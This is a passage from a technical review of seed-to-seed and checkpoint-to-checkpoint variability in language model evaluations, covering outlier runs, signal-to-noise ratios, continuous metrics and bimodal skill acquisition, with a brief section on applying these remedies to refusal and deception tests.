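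3. Fit a hidden Markov model. This is a statistical model that assumes each checkpoint is in one of a few unobserved states, here five. Each state has its own typical statistics and its own probabilities of moving to the other states. The fitting procedure adjusts all of these until the observed sequences become as likely as it can make them.
4. Label every checkpoint with a state.

At every size, normal runs moved through the five states in order, from 0 to 4. Seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters entered state 2 early, jumped straight to state 4, and later fell back to an earlier state. They skipped the move from state 2 to state 3, when the parameters of normal runs become smaller and less spread out. The variance of the singular values, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies different patterns in its input, rose during the jump and then fell sharply as the runs lost accuracy.

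To connect the maps with performance, van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state. Normal 410-million runs changed state at about steps 18,000, 35,000, 73,000 and 114,000. A run that changed at exactly those steps would have counts of 28, 17, 38, 41 and 30, which add up to 154. A linear regression then predicts the run's final score, meaning its standardised accuracy averaged over the four tests:

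predicted score = a + b₀n₀ + b₁n₁ + b₂n₂ + b₃n₃ + b₄n₄

Here n₀ to n₄ are the counts, and the regression sets a and the b's to fit the ten final scores as closely as possible. R² is the share of the variation in those scores that the fit accounts for.

They ran this regression for each size. They also labelled the 410-million checkpoints using hidden Markov models fitted to the smaller sizes, and used the resulting counts to predict the 410-million scores:

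| Size whose runs the hidden Markov model was fitted to | R² for that size's own scores | R² for the 410M scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 31M | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 70M | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 160M | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 410M | 0.99 | 0.99 |

All these figures use the complete run. When the team counted states over only the first part of training, the predictions were poor unless that part covered at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

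### What an R² of 0.99 proves with ten runs

The five counts always add up to 154, so only four are independent, and the regression fits four slopes and an intercept to ten scores. If the counts were pure noise, R² would still average 4/9, or 0.44. Significance at the usual 5% level requires an R² above about 0.81. None of the four smaller sizes reaches that on its own scores, so there is no good evidence that the maps predict differences among normal runs.

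Noise would hardly ever produce 0.99, so the maps at 410 million parameters plainly contain some real signal, but it is unclear how much. Van der Wal and colleagues print ten values for each regression, one per seed, and describe them as coefficients. The values look more like the predicted scores, because they sum to zero and their variance, divided by that of the actual scores, is close to R². For 410 million parameters, the value is −2.80 for seed 4 and −0.57 for seed 3, and the other eight lie between 0.29 and 0.49. Seed 4 alone accounts for about 80% of the sum of squares. A rule that gave one score to seed 4, another to seed 3 and a third to the other eight would reproduce 99.7% of the variation in these predictions.

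So the regression mostly has to separate two unusual runs from eight similar ones, which is easy because the unusual runs' maps look different. If seeds 3 and 4 had been the two best runs, the same counts would have fitted about as well, with different coefficients. The fit confirms that the two runs with unusual maps also had unusual scores, but it doesn't test whether an unusual map predicts a bad score in a run that was not used to fit the regression.

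A fairer test would fit the regression to nine runs and predict the tenth. Without seed 4, the only abnormal run is seed 3, which ended less than one standard deviation below the average. Nothing in those nine runs would lead an analyst to expect seed 4's −2.80. Van der Wal and colleagues do not report such a test.

The success of the maps from smaller models calls for the same caution. The 160-million map accounts for only 3% of the variation among its own runs but 96% among the 410-million runs, where there are outliers to detect. The 14-million map fails because it rates seed 4, the worst run, only slightly below average. In every case the small models supplied only the state labels, and the regression still used the final scores of the ten 410-million runs, which a developer partway through a first large run would not have.

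Hu and colleagues had 40 runs for each task, which makes a high R² much harder to reach by accident. They predicted how long a network took to reach a set accuracy. R² was high in the tasks where the maps forked, with some runs taking a different route: 0.98 for modular arithmetic, 0.96 for another artificial task and 0.91 for an image classifier without its stabilising components. It was 0.09 and 0.05, neither distinguishable from zero, in the two ordinary image tasks, where every run followed the same route. This supports the idea that maps can separate abnormal runs from normal ones. Hu and colleagues state that their regression is not a forecast from earlier steps, and they advise interpreting only statistically significant coefficients.

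### Why the warning comes so late

Step 120,000 is 84% of the way through training, so stopping a failing run there saves at most 16% of its computation. By then a developer could also test the checkpoint directly, and van der Wal and colleagues do not compare their regression with a forecast based on the checkpoint's accuracy.

The timing of the state changes may explain part of the delay. Normal runs at 410 million parameters entered state 3 at step 73,000 on average, with a spread of about 21,000 steps. A run still in state 2 at step 80,000 could therefore be either slow or failing. Step 115,000, two spreads past the average, is close to when the predictions became reliable. Early entry into state 2 is an even less useful warning sign, because normal runs entered it at step 35,000, give or take 24,000. At the smaller sizes, the timing hardly varied between seeds, but there were no outliers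 to detect.

The method is also hard to apply to a single run. It standardises each statistic across ten seeds and fits the hidden Markov model to all their checkpoints, so the first departure of seeds 3 and 4 stands out only against eight normal runs that had already finished. Barez and colleagues' caution about early warnings found in hindsight applies here. A developer without other runs has to rely on cruder signs, either a loss spike or an abrupt change in a parameter statistic compared with the same run's past. How often such signs appear in runs that recover cannot be determined from this suite, since only the two outliers had loss spikes.

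One strange checkpoint does not mean that a run has failed. Michaelov and colleagues traced most of the late-training disagreement among 345-million-parameter GPT-2 models to a single checkpoint of one run, saved at step 256,000. Someone who tested only that checkpoint would have misjudged the run, and testing the neighbouring checkpoints as well takes little extra work.

### How often outlier runs occur

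Two outliers in ten runs gives an estimated rate of 20%, but the exact binomial 95% interval extends from about 3% to 56%. Even at a true rate of 20%, a team that trained three runs would see no outlier about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). It would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or 59 runs if the rate were 5%. Three normal runs in a row are compatible with outlier rates as high as 71%.

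The other forty PolyPythias runs contained no outliers, so the upper end of the interval for the outlier rate in those sizes is about 9%. Both outliers were at 410 million parameters, but this is weak evidence that larger models fail more often, because two outliers placed at random among the fifty runs would fall in the same size 9 times in 49, or 18% of the time.

The failure rate also doesn't carry over from one training recipe to another. Hu and colleagues stopped their modular arithmetic runs from depending on the seed by adding layer normalisation, a standard stabilising component, and using smaller batches. They also made a stable image classifier erratic by removing similar components. A pilot run and a final run with different stabilising choices may therefore have different chances of failure.

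Outliers are a bigger problem for the error bars of a new-run forecast than ordinary seed variance. In the 410-million predictions, the eight normal runs lie within 0.2 of one another, and seed 4 lies about 3.1 below the lowest of them. An interval based only on the normal runs would be very narrow and would miss both outliers. A same-run forecast does better, provided the run has already gone wrong when it is measured. A run that still looks normal at step 60,000 could become an outlier later, and no one has measured how often that happens.

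Accuracy is mostly consistent across seeds in the suite, but the suite stops at 410 million parameters, and this consistency may not hold for larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order was fixed.

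## Score changes between checkpoints and seeds in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters

Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured how scores fluctuate in models of up to 32 billion parameters, far larger than the PolyPythias. They wanted to know which benchmarks developers can trust when choosing a recipe from small, cheap training runs. For each benchmark, they compared how much scores differ between models with how much they fluctuate for a single model.

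### Noise, signal and the ratio between them

The noise of a benchmark is the relative standard deviation of the scores of the last n checkpoints of one run. If those checkpoints score m₁ to mₙ, with average m̄, then

noise = sqrt(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²/(n − 1)) / m̄

Dividing by the average makes benchmarks with different scales comparable. The signal comes from the final scores of several models that used a similar amount of computation:

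signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise.

Suppose the last five checkpoints of a model score 40, 42, 41, 43 and 39. Their average is 41 and their standard deviation is 1.58, so the noise is 1.58/41, or 0.039. Four models trained on different data finish at 35, 38, 41 and 46, with an average of 40 and a range of 11. The signal is 11/40, or 0.275, and the ratio of signal to noise is about 7. If the four had finished at 40, 41, 41 and 42, the signal would be 0.049 and the ratio 1.3.

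When the gap between two models is small relative to the noise in their scores, chance can easily reverse their order. If the true gap is g points and each score has a standard deviation of s, comparing one checkpoint from each model will rank them wrongly with probability Φ(−g/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With s = 1.58, this happens almost one time in five for a gap of 2 points and practically never for a gap of 11 points.

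Scores within one group of models varied about as much on the benchmark CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) as on MMLU, with signals of 0.056 and 0.054. But the noise was 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, giving signal-to-noise ratios of 5.6 and 13.5. When Heineman and colleagues varied which of the last five checkpoints represented each model, their conclusions changed less on MMLU than on CommonsenseQA.

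### Whether results from small models hold for larger ones

A developer choosing between two sets of training data might train a small model on each and use the better model's data for the large model. Heineman and colleagues tested how often this works, using existing models trained on 25 data mixtures at sizes from 60 million to one billion parameters. For each of the 300 pairs of mixtures, they checked whether the small models ranked in the same order as the one-billion-parameter models. They call the share of pairs in the same order the decision accuracy, which would be 50% with random guessing.

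Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at R = 0.79, while neither signal nor noise alone showed much correlation. The researchers tried more than twenty definitions of signal and kept the one that predicted best, which probably inflates the correlation. The inflation must be small, though, because an ordinary relative standard deviation predicted almost as well.

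Developers also use small models to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a large model's score from its size and the amount of training. Here, one formula predicts the loss (the model's error when it has to produce the correct answer), and another turns the loss into a score:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

score = a/(1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fitting procedure chooses the other constants. Heineman and colleagues fitted the formulas to models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and predicted the scores of OLMo 2 13B. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the 13B model's scores fluctuated more across its last 30 checkpoints (R = 0.65).

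A forecast of a single final score cannot reliably be more precise than the amount that score fluctuates. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the forecast was wrong by 2.9% of the true score. The last 30 checkpoints varied by only about 0.2%, too little to explain the error. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the error was 15% and the checkpoint noise was 7.6%, so the same forecast could have looked much better or much worse against another checkpoint from the same run. Any test of a forecast method against a single final checkpoint has this problem.

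### Fluctuation in the last 30 checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues measured the noise of four OLMo 2 models over their last 30 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score:

| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next sentence) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
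| ARC Challenge (school science) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 25.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |

The noise on GSM8K and MBPP falls as models get larger, probably largely because the average score in its denominator rises. On HellaSwag and ARC Challenge it hardly changes between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models are not always easier to compare, because on some benchmarks their scores lie closer together. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 39.8 at the smallest size to 8.2 at the largest for HellaSwag, and from 8.7 to 2.0 for SocialIQA, a test of social common sense. The signals come from at least eight open models per size, built by different developers, so they reflect more than the effect of changing the data.

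The 2.3% for MMLU at 7 billion parameters looks out of line, and a single stray checkpoint probably explains it. When Heineman and colleagues recalculated the noise from random sets of five of the 30 checkpoints, 17% of the sets gave more than double the figure for all 30. A random set of five also has a 17% chance of including any particular checkpoint. One checkpoint that scored about 13% away from the others would account for the whole 2.3%. It is unclear from these figures whether the model was worse at that step or the evaluation went wrong. A forecaster should plot the scores before calculating a standard deviation, since one odd value can determine the result.

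If checkpoint scores are independent and normally distributed, an estimate of the noise from 20 checkpoints falls within 20% of the true value only about 78% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 50 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues report that 20 checkpoints gave an estimate within 20% of the right value almost every time on 34 of 39 benchmarks and benchmark averages. That result is too optimistic because they drew each set of 20 from the same 30 checkpoints that defined the right value.

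The range of scores is a poor substitute for the standard deviation because it grows with the number of checkpoints. With 30 independent scores, the range averages about four standard deviations. The 1.7-point range on ARC Challenge at one billion parameters therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

### One run as a stand-in for many

Heineman and colleagues tested whether fluctuation within one run is related to differences between runs. They trained 20 more one-billion-parameter models on one recipe, ten differing only in their initial parameters and ten only in the order of the data. For each benchmark, they averaged the scores of the last 20 checkpoints of each run, measured the spread of the ten averages within each group, and compared it with the fluctuation over the last checkpoints. Across benchmarks, the two were closely related, with an R² of 0.82 for initial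 parameters and 0.86 for data order.

A likely reason is that all these disturbances affect the same questions. If a benchmark has few questions, or many on which the model is nearly undecided, its score will move with either the latest batch of text or a different starting point. A team with only one run can therefore use its checkpoints to identify unreliable benchmarks. If HellaSwag barely moves between checkpoints while MBPP swings widely, repeated runs would most likely differ little on HellaSwag and a lot on MBPP. This is useful because the twenty runs took about 23,000 GPU-hours to train, and repeating the exercise at 32 billion parameters would take far more.

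The correlation does not give the size of the difference between runs, because R² measures how closely points follow a straight line, whatever its slope. Suppose three benchmarks have checkpoint noise of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. R² is 1 whether the runs spread by 0.5, 1 and 2 points or by 2, 4 and 8, so only repeated runs can distinguish the two cases.

Some of the correlation also arises because both measures of noise divide by the benchmark's average score, so a benchmark with very low scores tends to look noisy on both. A few such benchmarks can produce a high R² even if the relationship is weak among the others. For a refusal test outside the sample, the prediction is less certain than 0.82 suggests.

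A run's final checkpoints don't show whether the run is an outlier, because they all share its offset from the average across seeds. A run that has settled at an unusually low score looks as stable over its last 30 checkpoints as a normal one.

### How much the scores differ between seeds

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of seven billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. All ten processed the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial parameters. The last column of the table below gives a rough 95% error for a new-run forecast, calculated as for the MultiBERTs (1.96 × √2 × the standard deviation):

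| Benchmark | Average score (%) | Standard deviation across seeds | Error when one run predicts another |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.12 | ±0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.9 | 0.39 | ±1.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 39.7 | 0.87 | ±2.4 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 0.52 | ±1.4 |
| HumanEval (164 programming problems) | 11.9 | 1.75 | ±4.9 |

Each run contributed one final checkpoint, so the figures include checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise. With ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter of its value.

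None of the ten runs was a gross outlier on HellaSwag. In a group of ten, no member can be more than about three standard deviations from the average, so every run was within about 0.4 points of the average. This is reassuring for a model 17 times the size of the PolyPythias that failed, but zero outliers in ten runs is compatible with a true outlier rate of up to 31%.

Madaan and colleagues found that the spread stayed roughly constant as scores rose, and they suggest that their estimates may hold for models trained for longer. If so, a team could estimate the spread by training several runs only part of the way. But the study's runs covered only 210 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the number used to train OLMo 2 7B.

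They also conclude that the spread between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval that comes from the limited number of questions. This comparison makes the spread between seeds look relatively small, because it sets one standard deviation against 1.96 standard errors. If the seed figures are also multiplied by 1.96, they exceed the question-based interval on five of the 14 tests, including MMLU (1.12 points against 0.72) and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (1.71 against 1.07). On these tests, an error bar based only on the number of questions would be too narrow for a new run, even on exactly the same questions.

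*Physics of Language Models* reports results from eight runs at 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ and 1 to 3 on other multiple-choice and prediction tests. The variation was larger when the model had to write out an answer. It reached 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which both involve extracting facts from documents, and 3 to 5 points on other tests of this kind. The paper concludes that only architectural differences larger than these are meaningful.

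### Why the studies disagree about stability

| Runs | What the researchers compared the spread with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias: ten seeds at each of five sizes, 14 to 410 million parameters | The average of the ten runs | Accuracy mostly consistent, apart from two outliers |
| Ten seeds at 7 billion | The error from having a limited number of questions | Seed spread usually smaller |
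| Eight seeds at 1.3 billion | Gains of about 2 points between architectures | Too noisy for most comparisons |
| Twenty runs at 1 billion | Noise within a single run | Varies greatly by benchmark |

The two studies disagree partly because they measure spread in different units. If the swings at 1.3 billion parameters are the gaps between the best and worst of eight runs, each is about 2.8 standard deviations. A swing of 1 to 3 points then means a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 1.1, which overlaps with the figures for PIQA and ARC Challenge at seven billion parameters. The 4-point swing on LAMBADA becomes a standard deviation of 1.4, and the 9-point swing on FDA becomes 3.2. HellaSwag was among the steadiest tests in both studies.

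Whether the variation between runs counts as large also depends on the decision at hand. A standard deviation of 1.4 points looks small on a learning curve that climbs by tens of points, which is how van der Wal and colleagues viewed accuracy, but it is a serious obstacle when comparing two architectures that differ by 2 points. The outlier rule in the PolyPythias study can't be used to judge how large the ordinary variation is, because it measures each run's distance from the average in units of that variation.

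The choice of tests also matters. None of the four informative tests in Van der Wal and colleagues' study required the model to extract a fact, the kind of task on which scores varied most at 1.3 billion parameters. Both studies include LAMBADA, and its spread appears to differ between them, but the numbers published so far do not show whether the difference is real.

A forecaster should therefore compare the standard deviation across seeds on the particular test with the size of the change that would alter a decision.

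### Averaging checkpoints and smoothing the curve

The least compute-intensive way to reduce noise is to replace the final checkpoint's score with the average score of several checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the last five checkpoints for both the small and the large models. Decision accuracy on the combined score for all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. On individual benchmarks, the change was mostly under one point. It was slightly negative on five of the 16 knowledge tests in their main table, although they write that all but two tasks improved.

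Averaging the small models also reduced the scaling-law error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. On GSM8K, the error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points. But on one harder variant, it rose from 27 to 84 points, so averaging does not correct a formula that fits badly.

Averaging checkpoints helps more in forecasting the same run than in forecasting the average of its training recipe. Suppose runs' offsets from their recipe's average have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise has one of 0.4. Averaging five independent checkpoints reduces the noise around the run's own level from 0.4 to 0.18, but the typical distance from the recipe's average falls only from 0.89 to 0.82, because the offset remains. Neighbouring checkpoints probably share some of their fluctuation, which would make the gain smaller still. If the score is still rising by half a point per checkpoint, the average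 of the last five is also one point below the current level.

For runs that have not finished, Heineman and colleagues used an exponential moving average, which updates a running score at every checkpoint:

smoothed score = α × new score + (1 − α) × previous smoothed score

On HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and MMLU, smoothed scores from partly trained models predicted the models' final ranking better than single-checkpoint scores did at almost every point in training. A developer who used smoothed scores to decide which runs to stop early would therefore stop the wrong one less often.

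Smoothing also delays the detection of sudden changes. With α = 0.2, it cuts independent noise to a third. If the true score jumps by 20 points and stays there, the smoothed score rises by only 4 points at the next checkpoint and takes four checkpoints to cover more than half of the jump.

### Scoring by probability instead of right or wrong

Accuracy discards information, because a model that raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 20% may still choose another option and score zero. A continuous metric is based on the probability itself. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower values are better. If a model gives the six-byte answer "oxygen" a probability of 1/64, the result is 6/6, or 1 bit per byte. At a probability of 1/8, it is 0.5.

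The effect on models of up to one billion parameters was often dramatic:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio: usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio: bits per byte | Decision accuracy: usual score | Decision accuracy: bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |
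| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |

Small models solve hardly any GSM8K problems, so their accuracy is close to zero and mostly luck. Bits per byte can still distinguish them because it measures how much probability each model assigns to the correct solutions. Switching from accuracy to bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of benchmarks and reduced scaling-law error on 73%. On CommonsenseQA, however, a much higher signal-to-noise ratio did not lead to better decisions, and on SQuAD, a reading test, the scaling-law error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

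Decision accuracy is defined by comparing small and large models on the same metric. The 76.7% for GSM8K therefore measures how well a small model's bits per byte predicts a large model's bits per byte, not how well it predicts the number of problems the large model will solve.

Madaan and colleagues also compared continuous and ordinary scores, but they defined the signal-to-noise ratio differently, as the average score divided by the standard deviation across seeds. With continuous scores, this ratio rose from 46 to 382 on ARC Challenge and from 7 to 124 on HumanEval. But it can be high even for a test that doesn't distinguish between models. Their models were only guessing on MMLU, yet the ratio was 52 with accuracy and 348 with probabilities because all ten models scored about the same. The ratio used by Heineman and colleagues avoids this problem because its signal measures differences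 between models.

For forecasting from checkpoints, the monotonicity figures in the study by Madaan and colleagues are more useful. Monotonicity is the Kendall rank correlation between the scores of successive checkpoints and a steadily improving sequence:

monotonicity = (pairs of checkpoints in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If three successive checkpoints score 40, 43 and 42, two pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so the value is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. HellaSwag reached 0.99 with both accuracy and probabilities. COPA, a test of cause and effect with only 100 questions, rose from 0.56 with accuracy to 0.90 with probabilities. GSM8K fell from 0.74 to 0.30, so a continuous score does not always give a smoother curve.

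Changing the format of the questions can help as much as changing the metric. The standard version of MMLU lists four options and scores the model's most probable letter. MMLU-Cloze omits the list and compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. The switch cut the average spread between seeds from 0.57 to 0.22 points and raised monotonicity from 0.09 to 0.95.

Madaan and colleagues also followed a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its score on standard MMLU jumped after about 800 billion tokens, then overtook its score on the cloze version. Before the jump the standard score was flat, so a forecaster extrapolating from it alone would have missed the rise. The cloze score did not show when the jump would come, but the two scores correlated at 0.92 across 70 finished models, so it was a reasonable guide to which models would end up strong.

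Continuous scores cannot remove every difference between seeds, because on some skills the runs stay split however one scores them.

### Longer, shorter and filtered tests

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces checkpoint noise less than the binomial formula suggests. Heineman and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark of about 33,000 questions with AutoBencher, which uses a language model to write questions. This benchmark had the most checkpoint noise of the six they compared, more than even a 300-question sample of ARC Easy. Most of the six benefited from extra questions up to about 1,000, and some benefited little after that. BoolQ has little statistical error for its size but a lot of checkpoint noise, possibly because a small shift in a model's preference for "yes" changes many answers at once, which adding questions cannot average out.

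Very short tests are a bad way to compare checkpoints. Madaan and colleagues tried published subsets of 100 questions, chosen to reproduce a full benchmark's average score. With these subsets, the spread between seeds rose from 0.80 to 1.80 points on ARC Challenge and from 0.21 to 2.06 on HellaSwag. An evaluator could save money by using them for a single rough estimate, but would lose most of the ability to see small changes during training.

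Another approach is to keep only the parts of a test that separate models well. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects of MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the best 16 gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than all 57 did. They suspect that a low ratio indicates faulty questions. Of 20 subjects with known errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about seven would be there by chance.

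Madaan and colleagues looked for questions on which success correlated with a high overall score. The questions that separated weaker models often failed to separate stronger ones, so a subset chosen with early checkpoints could be the wrong one for the finished model. Removing the least informative questions also reduced the error only modestly and shifted the estimated accuracy.

### Which remedies could work for refusal and deception tests

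Neither study tested refusal or deception, so applying their results to safety is an inference. Averaging checkpoints should carry over most directly, since the arithmetic is the same for a refusal rate as for accuracy. It would also average out the randomness in sampled answers, but not a consistent error by the grader. Testing refusal would take more work, however, because a pretraining checkpoint has not yet learned to refuse. A team would have to post-train each of the five checkpoints before testing them, or average over checkpoints from post-training alone.

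Smoothing is easy to apply but risky because it delays the sign of a sudden change, and Barez and colleagues argue that a miss is worse than a false alarm. A team could use the smoothed curve for its forecast and investigate any checkpoint that departs sharply from it.

Bits per byte needs a fixed correct answer, and a refusal has no fixed wording. A team could measure the probability of one standard refusal phrase, but post-training might change the phrasing without changing how often the model refuses. Deception tests with set options suit this approach better, because the team can record the probability of the deceptive option at every checkpoint. For free-text answers, the closest equivalent is to sample each prompt many times and record the share of refusals. In either case, the team would need to check on finished models that the continuous score tracks the behaviour it cares about,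 as the correlation of 0.92 shows for the two versions of MMLU.

Filtering is the least suitable remedy. A harmful prompt that every model so far has refused provides no signal, so filtering would discard it. If the finished model complies with that prompt, a team using the filtered test would never find out.

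## Skills that some seeds learn and others do not

A standard deviation across seeds summarises runs well when they scatter around a common average. But on some skills, nearly every run either learns the skill or fails to, and few end up in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models to study such skills, and used the results to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

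### The dispute over sudden jumps

Most benchmark scores rise smoothly as models get larger or train for longer. On some tests, though, scores stay close to zero until models reach a certain size, then jump. Researchers call the abilities these tests measure emergent. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that the jumps are real, because a model needs a certain capacity to learn some concepts.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a ten-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time scores 11%, one at 90% scores 35%, and one at 99% scores 90%, so the score can jump even when the skill improves steadily. A continuous score, such as the probability of the right answer, should remove the jump. It usually does, but by Schaeffer and colleagues' own count, about 8% of the tasks with sharp jumps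 in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, kept them.

Zhao and colleagues disagree with part of each position. They argue that an individual run really does either learn the skill or not, but that the size at which this happens is partly luck. A model of a given size has some probability of learning the skill, and that probability usually changes gradually with size. The jump looks like a fixed threshold because researchers normally train only one model per size.

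### Counting and addition with hundreds of seeds

To see the whole range of outcomes, Zhao and colleagues trained 250 models of each size on a counting task and 200 of each size on addition. They varied size by adding layers and by widening each layer. In the counting task, the model received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and wrote out the sequence from one to the other. Training covered sequences of up to 30 numbers, and the test used 60. For addition, the model wrote the answer backwards with hints marking each position. Training covered lengths up to 35, and the test used 40. Success on the longer problems shows that a model has learned a general procedure.

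None of the smallest addition models could handle the longer problems. Scores split into a high group and a low group once models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer (the researchers' measure of width). More runs scored in the high group as model size increased.

The most common score jumped abruptly at a certain size, much as scores on emergent benchmarks do. The average rose more gradually. So did the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs, except between two and three layers, where success first became possible. These rises look gradual across the seven widths and eight depths tested, but some of those sizes are far apart, so a sharp change between neighbouring sizes could have gone unnoticed.

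Some runs succeeded at sizes too small for most runs to succeed. A researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum size needed.

To show how much a scaling curve depends on luck, Zhao and colleagues gave every seed its own curve across model sizes and scored the curves with two measures from earlier work. For a curve that rises overall, both start from the gap between the highest and lowest scores:

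linearity = gap / root mean square of the steps between sizes

breakthroughness = gap / root median square of the steps between sizes

Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give a linearity and a breakthroughness of 4. Scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.12, 0.9 and 0.92 give a linearity of 2.1 and a breakthroughness of 41, because breakthroughness uses the median step, which the one large step does not affect. On the counting task, seed 93 had the most sudden curve and seed 205 the most linear, with identical data and hyperparameters. These are the extremes of 250 seeds, so they are not typical. The points on each seed's curve are also effectively separate random draws, because the initial parameters a seed produces at different model sizes are not meaningfully related.

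An invented example shows how often such draws look like emergence. Suppose successful runs score 0.9, failed runs score 0.1, and the probability of success rises steadily over five sizes:

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

A team that trains one model per size cannot see the smooth rise in the average score. It has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0.1 to 0.9, which could come at any of the four steps. It has a 41% chance of seeing the score fall at least once as the model grows, and a 2% chance of seeing no change.

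On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose again as Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer models. Runs that scored above 50% did better as width increased, but over part of the range fewer runs scored that high. The probability of success therefore does not always increase with model size. The distribution of scores also changed suddenly at the width where average accuracy was lowest.

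### Whether a continuous score removes the groups

If all-or-nothing scoring caused the split, a continuous score should merge the two groups. Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by the loss on the worst digit of each answer, averaged over the test. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct digit. They chose the worst digit because an average over the answer can hide a failure. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 39 of the correct digits in a 40-digit answer and 0.01 to the other, the average loss is only 0.12, but the worst digit has a loss of 4.6 and the model will almost certainly get the answer wrong.

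The groups remained, most visibly at sizes where successes and failures were both common. The worst-digit loss is continuous, but it may exaggerate single mistakes. The language-model experiment is less open to this concern because it used the ordinary loss.

### Eighty versions of one language model

Training a language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They assigned new random values to the parameters of the final attention layer and of the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. They then trained all the parameters on news text mixed with MMLU training questions. They describe 80 such restarts per mixture for both the 0.5- and the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but an appendix gives 20 seeds per mixture, apparently for the larger model.

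With the smaller model, the outcome depended on the share of MMLU questions in the data:

| MMLU share of the data | Accuracy of the 0.5B runs on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All around or above 25% |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the runs that scored near 0% had not learned to reply with one of the offered options. The runs in the upper group had learned this format, and those well above 25% had also recovered some of the original model's knowledge. The larger model already scored at or above the guessing level with 10% MMLU data, and its runs split into groups only with smaller shares of MMLU data.

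When Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, runs on the 10% mixture still fell into separate groups. They confirmed this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest single-peaked one. A gap as large as theirs would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). The test does not show how many groups there are. There may be more than two, because the loss also separated some runs that accuracy had lumped together near zero. Continuous scores such as bits per byte can therefore make a split easier to see, but they do not remove it.

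The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds, by contrast, was smooth and single-peaked. A developer who followed only that loss could not have seen that the runs were splitting on MMLU. Unlike these runs, the two PolyPythias outliers had loss spikes that showed they were abnormal.

### Two rules for forming a question

Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules equally well, either moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different questions for the test sentences. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the wrong one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model scores about 100% on the test if it follows the right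 rule and about 0% if it follows the wrong one.

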